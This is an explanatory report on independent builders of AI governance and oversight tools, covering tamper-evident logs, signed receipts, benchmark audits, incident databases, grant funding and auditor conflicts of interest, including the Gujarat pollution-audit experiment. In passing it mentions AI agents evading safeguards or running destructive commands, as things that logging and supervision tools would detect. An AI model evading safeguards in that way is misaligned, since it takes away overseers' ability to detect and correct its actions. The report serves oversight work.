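# Building AI Governance Tools as an Independent: Funding, Credibility and the Verification of Deployed Systems

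## What do independent builders of AI governance tools do, and why is their position difficult?

AI governance is the work of setting rules for how organisations build and use artificial intelligence, and checking whether organisations follow them. A governance tool is software, data or a procedure that helps people inside or outside an organisation oversee an AI system. Examples include a record of what a system did, a set of questions for testing it, a list of past failures, and a form that a hospital fills in before it buys a chatbot. Companies, universities, government agencies and nonprofits produce many of these tools. Others come from people who work alone or nearly so.

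An independent builder is a person or very small team making governance tools without the backing of an AI company, government, university or large nonprofit. Some have registered a company, but they still count as independent because the company is often just the founder.

Independent builders usually want to oversee a deployed system, meaning an AI model together with the software, instructions and safeguards through which people use it. A third party is anyone who is not the maker, operator or customer of such a system. An auditor is a third party that checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. An evaluator tests what a model or system does, with or without a standard to judge it by. People often confuse the two. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that look at whole AI systems, found that most had no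 external, independent auditor and looked more like evaluations than formal audits. Independent builders sometimes audit or evaluate systems themselves, but much of what they make is tools for other people's audits and evaluations.

Independent builders differ from several groups that do similar work. A paid vendor sells governance software to the organisations that run AI systems, so its customers are also the parties being overseen. *PASTA* (2026), a paper on automated compliance checking, treats these commercial platforms as a separate category. An evaluation nonprofit has staff, a budget and sometimes an arrangement with AI developers to test their models. An academic has a university salary and a recognised route to publication. A company's safety team can see inside the system but answers to the company. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) puts academic groups, independent labs and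 outside auditors together as "evaluation providers". That grouping is reasonable for mapping who publishes test scores but too coarse here, because a person with no institution has quite different problems from a laboratory with a payroll.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) counts an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can choose their methods and publish without undue influence, can run and repeat the tests, and can continue the work over time. An independent builder usually has the freedom to choose methods and publish, but has limited ability to run tests and to still be running them a year later.

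### The kinds of tool

Some tools record what a system did. AIR Blackbox, an open-source program, sits between an application and the AI model it calls. According to its developer's product page, it logs every call and chains the entries together so that later changes can be detected. *Solo dev, no VC, one mission*, by the same developer, describes a companion scanner that reads a company's Python code and runs more than 14 checks tied to six articles of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

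One project looks for faults in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models. In *Independent audits of AI benchmarks with receipts anyone can re-run* (2026), a solo researcher reports auditing eight benchmarks without pay. Each audit checks the files shipped with the benchmark, publishes evidence that others can re-run, and gives the benchmark's authors a right of reply. The researcher found that at least 15.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a popular programming benchmark, were defective.

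An incident database collects cases of things going wrong. Damien Charlotin maintains one, largely alone, of legal decisions in cases where generative AI had invented material, typically citations to rulings that don't exist. He is a legal scholar at the HEC Paris business school, so he is a borderline case of an independent builder. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) used his database for its estimate of 712 decisions worldwide. By April 2026 the count had passed 1,300, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* (2026), and Charlotin notes that several court decisions have mentioned the database. The Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation, curates the general-purpose AI Incident Database, which held 1,365 records in the snapshot analysed in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026). Both databases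 include only failures that became public.

AI Lab Watch, a one-person website, published a scorecard rating AI companies on safety and linked each score to the material behind it. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, its maker admitted to not feeling great about the scores but thought them much better than any substitute then available. The Future of Life Institute, a large nonprofit, now does something similar with a panel of reviewers, who graded companies across six domains for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and gave three companies failing grades.

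The last kind of tool is templates and standards, which organisations can adopt instead of inventing their own. Alygn, a young institution incorporated in Texas, is drafting a public list of questions for organisations to ask about their own AI deployments, including whether a system widens or narrows people's choices, whether it informs or manipulates, and whether it treats physical safety as a fixed limit. Alygn says the list is not a certification scheme.

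### Black-box access, hashes and signatures

Black-box access, which any ordinary customer has, means being able to send inputs to a system and see its outputs. A tester with only this access can't inspect the model's internal workings, read the operator's hidden instructions or look at the safety filters. Adan and colleagues argue that relying on it rules out rigorous evaluation of many properties that matter for safety. Some investigators see it differently. A journalist whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed for the 2024 study described below thought inside access could be "a trap", since outputs are what affect people's lives.

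A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed public recipe computes from a file. SHA-256, a common recipe, gives 64 characters whatever the file's length. Changing one comma gives a completely different 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. PRML, a self-funded project from 2026, uses hashes to show that an evaluator set the pass mark before a test. The evaluator first writes nine details, including the pass mark, into a file and hashes it. An independent authority then stamps the hash with the time. If the evaluator later lowers the pass mark, the file no longer matches the hash. PRML's funding page (2026) claims only that this shows the pass mark was set first, not that the test result is correct.

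Hashes can also make a log tamper-evident, meaning that people can detect later changes to it. The usual method is to include in each entry the hash of the entry before it, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain from there on. An operator who controls the whole log could still recompute every hash after the change, so careful designs periodically store a hash somewhere the operator doesn't control. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, stores them on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly.

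To sign a file digitally, the signer uses software to combine it with a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. On the 2026 funding page for proofbundle, a tool that issues signed receipts for AI test results, the maintainer compares the signature to a seal on a recipe card, which shows who wrote the card and that nobody changed it, "not that the cake tastes good". The checker must also know whose public key it is. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a draft internet standard for signed records of AI decisions, assumes a trustworthy key and warns that if the key is stolen years later, receipts with earlier dates also come into doubt.

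### What a survey of 390 tools found

Most of these projects are recent. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) give the best picture of what came before in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*. They started in August 2022 with 148 tools from audit studies, news articles, government reports and existing lists. They sorted these into categories, then searched Google and GitHub for more in categories with few examples, reaching 390 tools by September 2023. They also held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, asking which tools people used and what got in the way.

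Most of the tools served two stages of an audit. Of these, 184 helped auditors find or write standards, and 116 measured how a system performed. Far fewer served the other stages: 43 for discovering harms, 42 for collecting data, 13 for advocacy, 12 for controlled access to models or data, and 2 for communicating results. These counts add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages. The researchers found no registry where auditors could post their reports and no tool for cleaning and managing audit data, which practitioners complained took most of their time.

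The interviews help explain this. For-profit firms had built three quarters of the controlled-access tools, and their intended users were wary. One civil society auditor said that people given access are usually "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Auditors who collected data from outside had more freedom but much more maintenance work, because their scrapers (programs that copy data from websites) kept breaking. Several wanted long-term funding for this work, and one suggested giving tools expiry dates.

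Another finding is that auditors often wrote their own tools even when open-source ones existed. The existing tools did not fit their needs well, and a home-made tool could also give its owner's findings more weight inside an organisation. An independent builder's most likely users may therefore prefer to build their own tools.

The study by Ojewale and colleagues has limits as evidence about independent builders. They recruited through their own professional networks and searched in English. Their interviewees worked for companies, universities, government agencies, newsrooms and nonprofits, and two start-up leaders were probably the closest to independent builders. The study therefore covers the customers and competitors of people working alone, and gives only indirect evidence about those people.

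Some gaps have since narrowed. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) set out what an organisation should log over a model's life, including who approved each change, and released a Python library that does this logging. In one of their scenarios, a bank's mortgage chatbot has misled a customer. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, with what instructions, and on whose authority, but this information is now often scattered across email threads and configuration files. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) documents harms involving AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. It records how each failure came about, which several older databases do not.

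The larger imbalance seems to persist. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop abstract, still lists harms discovery, communication and advocacy as neglected. However, it draws on the same 35 interviews, though it now counts over 400 tools, so it adds little new evidence. Meanwhile, tamper-evident logging has become crowded. The bibliography of *Agent Flight Recorder* alone includes three community projects that do it. A plausible reason is that a programmer can start building a logging tool at home without anyone's permission, whereas finding victims or campaigning for a remedy requires contacts.

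### What people were proposing in 2026

Manifund, a website where people post projects and donors pledge money to them, gives a fair view of the range of AI governance tools that independents build. The project pages are pitches for funding, and the builders supply the figures in them.

Among the more developed tools, proofbundle has a single maintainer, 2,017 automated tests and three independently written verifiers that agree on a shared set of test cases. The maintainer has also disclosed faults in the software, including two bugs that made it accept receipts it should have rejected. PRML exists in four programming languages, and the UK AI Security Institute lists its adapter in the catalogue for Inspect, the institute's testing framework. PRML's maker also read all 29 published case studies from a Singapore government programme for testing AI products, and could work out the rule for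 passing in only three. This was useful governance research that required only patience and public documents. Another maintainer runs ten open-source tools alone, including VAOL, a signed log of AI decisions.

SJK Systems, a one-founder company, is at an earlier stage. It has a working product that supervises AI agents as they type commands into a computer, and it is seeking funding to publish a classification of risky behaviour, such as destructive commands or exposed passwords, and a set of invented scenarios to test for it. BiasClear scans chatbot answers for persuasion techniques like false authority and emotional loading. Its developer, who spent 11 years in retail banking, explains in *I built an open source tool that audits AI persuasion* (2026) that the core detectors can't be retrained, so nobody can train them to ignore these techniques, and asks readers to criticise the design.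 *Funding to work on global AI safety and governance infrastructure* comes from a sole founder at an even earlier stage, and describes the work so far as mostly private, conceptual and self-funded.

### Money, testing and trust

Nearly all of these builders face the same circular problem. Without money, they don't get their tools independently tested, and without testing, people have little reason to trust the tools. Without that trust, the builders get neither access to the systems that need overseeing nor the money to pay for testing.

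proofbundle is the clearest case. Its own tests are numerous, but the person who wrote the code also directs the testing, and a blind spot in one can easily carry over to the other. The maintainer therefore wants a professional security review, and argues that evaluators can't rely on the receipts until there is one. The project had raised nothing from outside. OSTIF, a nonprofit that arranges security reviews of open-source software, turned down an inquiry because it concentrates on widely used software, and invited the maintainer to come back as adoption grows. Adoption is waiting for the review, in other words, and the review is waiting for adoption.

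The lack of trust in independent builders' work can be seen in how it is cited. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that it cites the community logging projects "for problem framing". Some of this is academic convention about forum posts and code repositories, and it need not reflect a view of the software. Either way, the builder's work is cited as evidence that the problem exists but gets no credit as a solution.

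AI developers decide who can examine their models and on what terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors of the leading AI companies be free of commercial influence and have deep expertise in evaluation, safety and security. A person working alone can often meet the independence requirement better than a large firm. Demonstrating expertise is harder without previous audits, which also require access to models.

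The loop doesn't constrain all builders equally. Charlotin's database needs no company's cooperation, because courts publish their rulings, and a sceptical reader can look up the ruling behind an entry. Judges and reporters came to rely on it, though its page mentions no formal review. A scorecard that links to its evidence has some of the same advantage. Cryptographic software has none, because a user of proofbundle would not have noticed the two faulty-acceptance bugs by looking at a receipt. So builders who promise the strongest proof tend to have the greatest need for someone else to vouch for their tools, and that vouching costs them the most.

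Another explanation for the lack of money is that few people want the product. The benchmark researcher writes that audits are "demand-constrained" and gives the example of SWE-bench Verified. The field kept reporting scores on this test for two years although, by the researcher's account, everyone knew that its answers had leaked into training data. PRML's maker describes adoption of this kind of checking as close to zero, and reports an assurance firm's objection that its managed assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing starts. A grant and a clean security review would address neither the low adoption nor the firm's objection. PRML's maker will put the project into maintenance mode if, by 1 February 2027, nobody has made the receipts a condition for accepting an evaluation, paid for work that uses them, or built them into a testing framework.

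## Who funds this work, and how much reaches people working alone?

Most of the grant money an independent builder could hope for comes from AI safety philanthropy, meaning foundations and rich donors who want to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest last updated on 1 November, covers thirteen funders whose expected giving for the year totals about $1.85 billion. Manifund calls many of the figures best guesses, and the total counts some dollars twice because funders give to one another, but the overall scale is probably right.

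Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides more than half of this funding. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and it expects to allocate $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. Its 232 grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is next with an expected $250 million, followed by Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, with $200 million.

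People working alone mostly can't apply to these funders. Seven of the thirteen, with about $1.71 billion (92% of the total), take no general applications and look for projects themselves. The OpenAI Foundation has published no way to apply for AI safety work. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, doesn't answer most proposals it receives.

Coefficient runs open calls for particular purposes. One pays for training, events and online infrastructure for the field. Another, Project Tailwind, is for founders of new AI safety organisations, with funding starting at $200,000. Coefficient paused its call for AI governance proposals, the closest match for a governance tool, partly to give its staff more time to seek out projects.

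Other funders sometimes run temporary themed calls. One in autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. It invited "builders" as well as researchers, but most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, and it closed on 23 October.

The six funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million. Most of that comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main 2026 round recommended 115 grants to 114 organisations, and from Lightcone Commons, a new platform for joint grantmaking. The other four, BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund, mainly serve individuals and young projects. Together they expect to give about $33 million, just under 2% of the total.

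A tool's subject affects its chance of funding, as does its size. These funders care chiefly about catastrophic risk, so a log that could show whether a powerful AI agent had evaded its safeguards fits their purposes. A database of invented court citations or a checklist for buying a hospital chatbot mostly doesn't, however useful it may be.

### Where an individual can apply

The table shows the programmes open to individuals around 1 November 2026, plus the grantmaking.ai round, which closed in July. The figures come from Manifund's bulletin.

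| Programme | Size of grant | Time to a decision | Given so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | up to $20,000 | 5 days on average | 1,181 grants, $3.5 million |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | up to $200,000, usually from $20,000 | 12 days on average | 95 grants, $5.7 million |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | about 4 weeks | no total published |
| Manifund | up to $500,000 | sometimes days | about 167 projects, $7.05 million in 2026 |
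| Falcon Fund, on Manifund | mostly $25,000–$150,000 | about a week | 5 grants, $140,000 by late September |
| Transformative AI Fund | typically $10,000–$150,000 | 6–8 weeks, currently longer | no grants public yet |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no sizes published | first reply within 21 days | no total published |
| Lightcone Commons | no sizes published | about two months in the first round | about $45 million expected |
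| grantmaking.ai | $5,000–$50,000 | about a month | 33 grants, $1 million |

BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, makes by far the most grants. It has made 1,276, worth $9.15 million, nearly all in 2026. Its Rapid Grants average about $3,000, enough for some computing time or a conference trip. Its Career Transition Grants average nearly $60,000 and take most of the money, but they are meant to move people into full-time safety work, so they support a tool only if building it is the recipient's new job. Seed Grants look like the best match for a builder, but as of November the projects BlueDot had publicly said it wanted to fund with them were still all in biosecurity.

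Part of this money comes from Coefficient, the largest funder, which gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years and handed it a programme for people changing careers in September 2026. So some of Coefficient's money reaches individuals, in small amounts and through an intermediary.

Some donors on Manifund are regrantors, who spend a budget from another donor at their own discretion. The average project funded in 2026 received about $42,000, but individual grants are typically much smaller. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants from April 2025 to June 2026, and more than half are below $10,000. Forethought, a research organisation, received the largest total, $365,000 from five regrantors.

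Judging by their titles, few of the 146 paid for tools to oversee AI. Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for the UK AI Security Institute's framework, received $50,000 from three regrantors. A project to contribute software to the same framework full-time for three months received $20,000. FragGuard, a tool for spotting malicious use that is spread over several sessions with a model, got $2,000, and a detector of AI-written material got $500. Regrantors do fund this kind of work, but the sums rarely cover more than a few months of one person's time.

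The grantmaking.ai round gives the clearest success rate, having funded 33 of 581 applications (about 6%), with an average grant of $30,303. The organisers screened out 143 applications, and reviewers endorsed 91. Anton Makiievskyi, an individual donor, provided the $1 million, and Manifund handled the payments. The launch notice, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, named three reviewers and said that applicants needed no company or charity.

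So the round ran out of money, and at least 58 projects that a reviewer had endorsed got nothing from it. Someone replying to a question under the launch notice had said that there seemed to be more money around than great applicants, which may be true of the field as a whole. Before launch, the team had hoped to keep giving about $1 million a month if the first round went well. A retrospective on 14 August mentioned "many ideas for the future", but the team had announced no further round by November.

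### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund was the obvious place to apply for someone with an early idea and no institution. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million. Anyone could apply at any time without an introduction. Its managers closed it in August 2026.

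In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, an outgoing manager gives several reasons for closing the fund. Few others funded AI safety in 2017, but many do now. The managers thought their other work was more valuable. They also doubted that full-time grantmakers stay close enough to real projects to spot good ideas that others overlook.

The reason that matters most to independent builders is legal. The manager writes that the grants they were most excited about often created the most legal risk for the charity. These included grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. They took up disproportionate staff time, and the manager began to avoid considering some of them.

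A charity that pays another charity can generally rely on the recipient's legal status. When it pays a person, it has to make sure, and if necessary show the tax authorities, that the money served a charitable purpose. This work costs about the same for a $20,000 grant as for a $200,000 one. The manager calls the charity's caution reasonable and says leaving was a matter of preference.

The fund had shrunk long before it closed. It made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, but its public database lists only 20 for 2025, worth $1.2 million.

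About $2.8 million of the remaining $3.7 million is going to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million seeds the Transformative AI Fund, which the same charity houses under a new full-time head, Lowe Lundin. EA Funds argues that many institutional funders don't make grants as small as $25,000, though a first grant of that size often decides whether a pilot runs. The new fund still takes open applications and can make grants to individuals, which the charity is trying to make less cumbersome. No grant from the new fund was public by 1 November, so it's too early to tell whether that has worked.

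Lightcone Commons avoids part of the legal problem because it can pay individuals and for-profit companies and doesn't require charitable status. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Funders who want to back the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The first round closed to applications in August, but by 1 November the platform had not published a list of recipients, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the roughly $45 million had gone to individuals.

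### Too few people to read the applications

A rough estimate from March 2026 is that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Together they direct more than $1 billion this year, or tens of millions of dollars each, so a day spent on a $15,000 request takes time away from much larger grants.

A grantmaker has to find out who the applicant is, whether they have the skill to do the work, and whether the project could do harm. These checks take roughly the same time whatever the size of the grant. One estimate, from a discussion of an earlier grant round, puts the time for an application from a stranger at a minimum of five hours and often ten, beyond reading the form, for interviews, references and a closer look at the plan. Ten hours is an hour for every $100,000 of a $1 million grant, but an hour for every $1,000 of a $10,000 grant.

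In the grantmaking.ai round, for example, three reviewers had about four weeks to assess the 438 applications that remained after screening. Spending five hours on each would have taken 2,190 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Even working full time on the round, the three reviewers had only about 480 hours between them, or a little over an hour per application. They must have relied on quicker signs of quality, presumably including what they already knew about the applicants and what other people had written on the platform, both of which help unknown builders least.

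Other small-grant programmes have the same problem. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that runs a grant programme open to all subjects, funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. According to its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), some good ideas lost out because the organisers couldn't examine them deeply enough to feel comfortable. A governance tool built on cryptography is likely to lose out this way, because a reviewer without the right training can't tell whether its code is sound.

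Not everyone agrees that a shortage of reviewers is the main problem. The outgoing Long-Term Future Fund manager thinks that, at the scale of billions, hours of evaluation matter less than the ability to notice important things that others have missed. The head of the new fund thinks the shortage is of organisations that can hire people and put money to use. Both views concern how to spend very large sums well. A person asking for $30,000 has the more immediate problem of getting somebody to read the proposal carefully.

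BlueDot gets around the cost by making grants so small that a bad one hardly matters. It gave 104 Rapid Grants in the second half of October, about six a day. This works for a $3,000 grant but would be hard to do for a security audit, which can cost $40,000.

### Funders of public-interest software

Builders whose tools are open source can also try funders that support software as a public good and have no particular interest in AI catastrophe. The most accessible is NLnet, a Dutch foundation that distributes European Commission money alongside its own. Individuals can apply, and there is a deadline every two months. According to NLnet's *Apply for funding*, grants run from €5,000 to €50,000, projects that prove themselves can receive more, and the results must carry a free or open-source licence. Some of its funds also provide security audits, which several of these builders need.

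AI governance tools have recently become much harder to fund through NLnet. Its main new programme has €7 million, against €21.6 million for the earlier Commons Fund, and NLnet expects to allocate all of it by early 2027, according to its *Restack Guide for Applicants*. The terms in *Restack* exclude projects related to generative AI unless more than a million people already use them and they bear directly on core internet infrastructure. No solo-built audit tool comes close to meeting those conditions. The programme does welcome software that secures the supply chain or makes results reproducible, so a builder with a general-purpose signing or logging tool might still qualify by leaving AI out of the proposal.

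Funding can also depend on how the code is written. NLnet's *Apply for funding before November 3rd 2026* (2026) says that work mostly generated by language models is ineligible, and that the next version of the policy will allow no exceptions for new projects. This will hurt people who maintain a lot of software alone, since they have the strongest reason to let AI write some of it.

NLnet did fund an AI audit-trail tool under the older programme. *Provability Fabric* describes a project, funded from April 2026, that lets outsiders check what an AI system was allowed to do and what it did. NLnet lists it as run by "DeepMind/Stanford", though one grant can't show that this affiliation secured the funding. The grant shows that NLnet saw value in such tools shortly before its main programme stopped accepting most of them.

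Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency runs the Sovereign Tech Fund, which supports basic open-source technology that other software depends on. In spring 2025, the fund's *Applications Open* set a minimum of €50,000, about the top of NLnet's normal range, and allowed applicants to include a security audit in the work. It also excluded projects that other public bodies had funded. NLnet's money comes partly from the European Commission, so a builder who wins a small NLnet grant may become ineligible for a larger German one.

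### One maintainer's nineteen applications

Ogulcan Aydogan, the London software engineer behind the VAOL log, has tried most of these routes. He asked for $80,000 on Manifund. Of that, $40,000 would pay for an outside security audit of the code that signs VAOL's records, $25,000 for testing a companion tool against 12 ways of tampering with a model, and $15,000 for computing. As of 1 May 2026, the listing had raised nothing.

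He also reported 19 applications to other funders. None had paid out, though some were still under review. Nine of the 19 went to NLnet, three to the Sovereign Tech Fund and three to OpenAI's cybersecurity grants. The rest included applications to Mozilla, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Open Technology Fund, which supports software for internet freedom.

At least ten of the 19 applications had gone to two funders that then changed. The Long-Term Future Fund closed, though it passed live applications to Lightcone Commons if the applicants had agreed. NLnet moved to the programme that excludes most AI projects. The nine NLnet proposals presumably fell under the older rules, but new proposals for the same tools would fall under the new rules.

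The size of the request may also have worked against him. It was above the normal ceiling at both NLnet and grantmaking.ai, though the audit alone would have fitted under both. But an audit is hard to fund while a tool has few users, as proofbundle's maintainer found, and Aydogan lists low adoption as a risk.

### How many applications does one grant take?

At grantmaking.ai, 33 of 581 applications succeeded, or 5.7%. If a builder sends several applications, each with that chance of success and independent of the others, the chance that all of them fail is 0.943 raised to the number of applications. For 12 applications this is 0.496, so the builder has a slightly better than even chance of at least one grant. Reaching a 90% chance takes 40 applications.

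By the same calculation, someone who sent 19 applications would have about a 33% chance of receiving no funding. Aydogan's lack of success is therefore weak evidence about the quality of his tools.

One builder's applications tend to succeed or fail together, because a builder usually sends much the same proposal everywhere, and a weakness that puts off one reader will put off others. Suppose half of all applicants have no chance with any funder and the other half have an 11.4% chance each time, so that the average success rate is still 5.7%. Twelve applications would then give a randomly chosen applicant a 38% chance of a grant, instead of the 50% they would give if every application had an independent 5.7% chance. No number of further applications could raise that 38% above 50%.

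The judges overlap as well. Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch reviewed the grantmaking.ai round, and all three are also regrantors on Manifund, where Abramovitch leads the Falcon Fund. Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates projects for Lightcone Commons, which imports applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the old Long-Term Future Fund. The same few people may therefore review all of a builder's applications, even if the builder submits five.

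The 5.7% acceptance rate doesn't generalize to other funders either. Astral Codex Ten's rate was similar at 6.4%, and a small fund for research on keeping AI systems correctable funded eight of more than 100 applicants. But the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 54% of the applications it hadn't rejected at first glance, according to EA Funds' *December 2021*. BlueDot's totals leave out refusals, so no rate can be calculated from them. A builder who is known to a reviewer and whose tool addresses catastrophic risk probably has a much better chance than one in eighteen. Someone with a tool for checking hiring software should expect almost nothing from most of these funders, and sending more applications won't help much.

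## How does the source of the money affect a builder's independence?

Besides grants, a builder might take money from the company whose system the tool examines, businesses that buy the tool, or investors. Some researchers want AI companies to pay into a shared fund for outside assessments. Many builders go unpaid. Every payer wants something, and a builder who needs the next payment has a reason to provide what the payer wants, even if nobody asks for a false result.

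### When the examined company pays

In most audit markets, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and a reputation for strictness may deter others. The company can also shop around for a lenient auditor.

Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud before the company collapsed. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) use this case to warn about conflicts of interest among AI assessors. They add that some assessors hold shares in AI companies, often because they used to work there, and that others may later take jobs at a company they assessed. The pressure to please a client is probably worse for an independent builder than for a large firm, because one contract could be most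 of a year's income.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that paying auditors differently can make them more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different payment system there for two years with the state's pollution regulator, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

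Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

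The researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced return visits to check a random 20% of readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
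- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

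The new system cut these false reports by about 80% but didn't end them. 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors signing up.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollutants and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The researchers attribute this to how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times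 the limit. The size of the effect also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

### How much of this applies to AI?

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could accept a higher fee without reporting more accurately.

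AI auditors are surely tempted to please paying clients too, but Gujarat's remedy is harder to copy in AI. The law in Gujarat required the audits, and a plant that refused risked losing its water and electricity. Even so, about three in ten plants submitted no report in a given year. If audits are voluntary, an AI company can refuse any auditor it dislikes.

The Gujarat regulator could also shut a plant, and the researchers expected plants to clean up only if an honest report would have negative consequences for them. A critical report on an AI system often has no comparable consequence.

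Measurement also differs. A back-check in Gujarat measured the same chemical at the same outlet, whereas a company may change an AI system between two visits, and evaluators often disagree about what to measure. However, anyone can repeat some AI tests at little cost if the tester publishes the files.

Random assignment works best with many clients and many auditors, and Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so their auditors would soon be assigned to the same clients again. The many employers, banks and hospitals that use AI products are more like Gujarat's factories.

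The back-checks may be the part that suits independent builders best. Few people working alone could audit a large AI company, but some could repeat a random sample of another auditor's tests. Gujarat's back-checkers came from colleges that never competed for the audits they checked, a condition a solo tester could easily meet.

### A shared fund for assessments

Koivula and Tlaie propose something close to Gujarat's central fund. Each leading AI company would pay a suggested 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. At 2025 spending levels, that came to between $10 million and $50 million per company, similar to what large listed American companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors.

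An assessor would then lose nothing by upsetting a particular company. Assessors working with a single company would also rotate after a set period, though this would lose some accumulated knowledge, and they would have a protected way to report interference. The plan calls for a second person to review the work, but it has no equivalent of Gujarat's unannounced back-checks or accuracy bonus. By the Gujarat researchers' reasoning, central payment with weak checking could let assessors do careless work and still collect their fee.

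The main objection to the plan is that the payments would be voluntary. A company unhappy with its results could stop contributing, and a company that never joined would escape both the cost and the scrutiny. A compulsory levy would solve this but would need legislation.

The nearest precedent, the AI Safety Fund, isn't encouraging. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set it up in October 2023 with more than $10 million. Koivula and Tlaie want the Forum to start their proposed fund, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund, and they cite the Meridian Institute's independent management of that fund as a model. But according to Manifund's funder bulletin, Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the money itself since then. The AI Safety Fund has named no new grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down.

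Competition law is another problem, because rivals would be pooling money and influencing the terms of a service they all use. Koivula and Tlaie think it would help if a nonprofit with members from civil society managed the fund. Even with a fund, a company would still have to give assessors access to its systems.

Most independent builders would gain little directly from the fund. Assessors would need strong internal security, approved methods and a record of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). These requirements are reasonable for people who handle unreleased models, but they would mostly exclude newcomers. Builders might benefit more if the fund also paid for the tools that assessors use.

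### Customers, investors and the sale of Promptfoo

Selling a tool to businesses creates different incentives depending on why they buy it. A company that buys a security test wants to find faults before an attacker does, so it has reason to want an honest test, but much less reason to publish the results. A company that buys a compliance tool may mainly want a clean report to show a regulator or a client. This could tempt the seller to make the checks easy to pass, or to drop the ones that customers complain about.

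Investors want a return, which for a software start-up usually means fast growth or a sale. This gives the founder a reason to build for large companies instead of journalists or public agencies with no budget. If the start-up is sold, the highest bidder may be a company whose products the tool tests.

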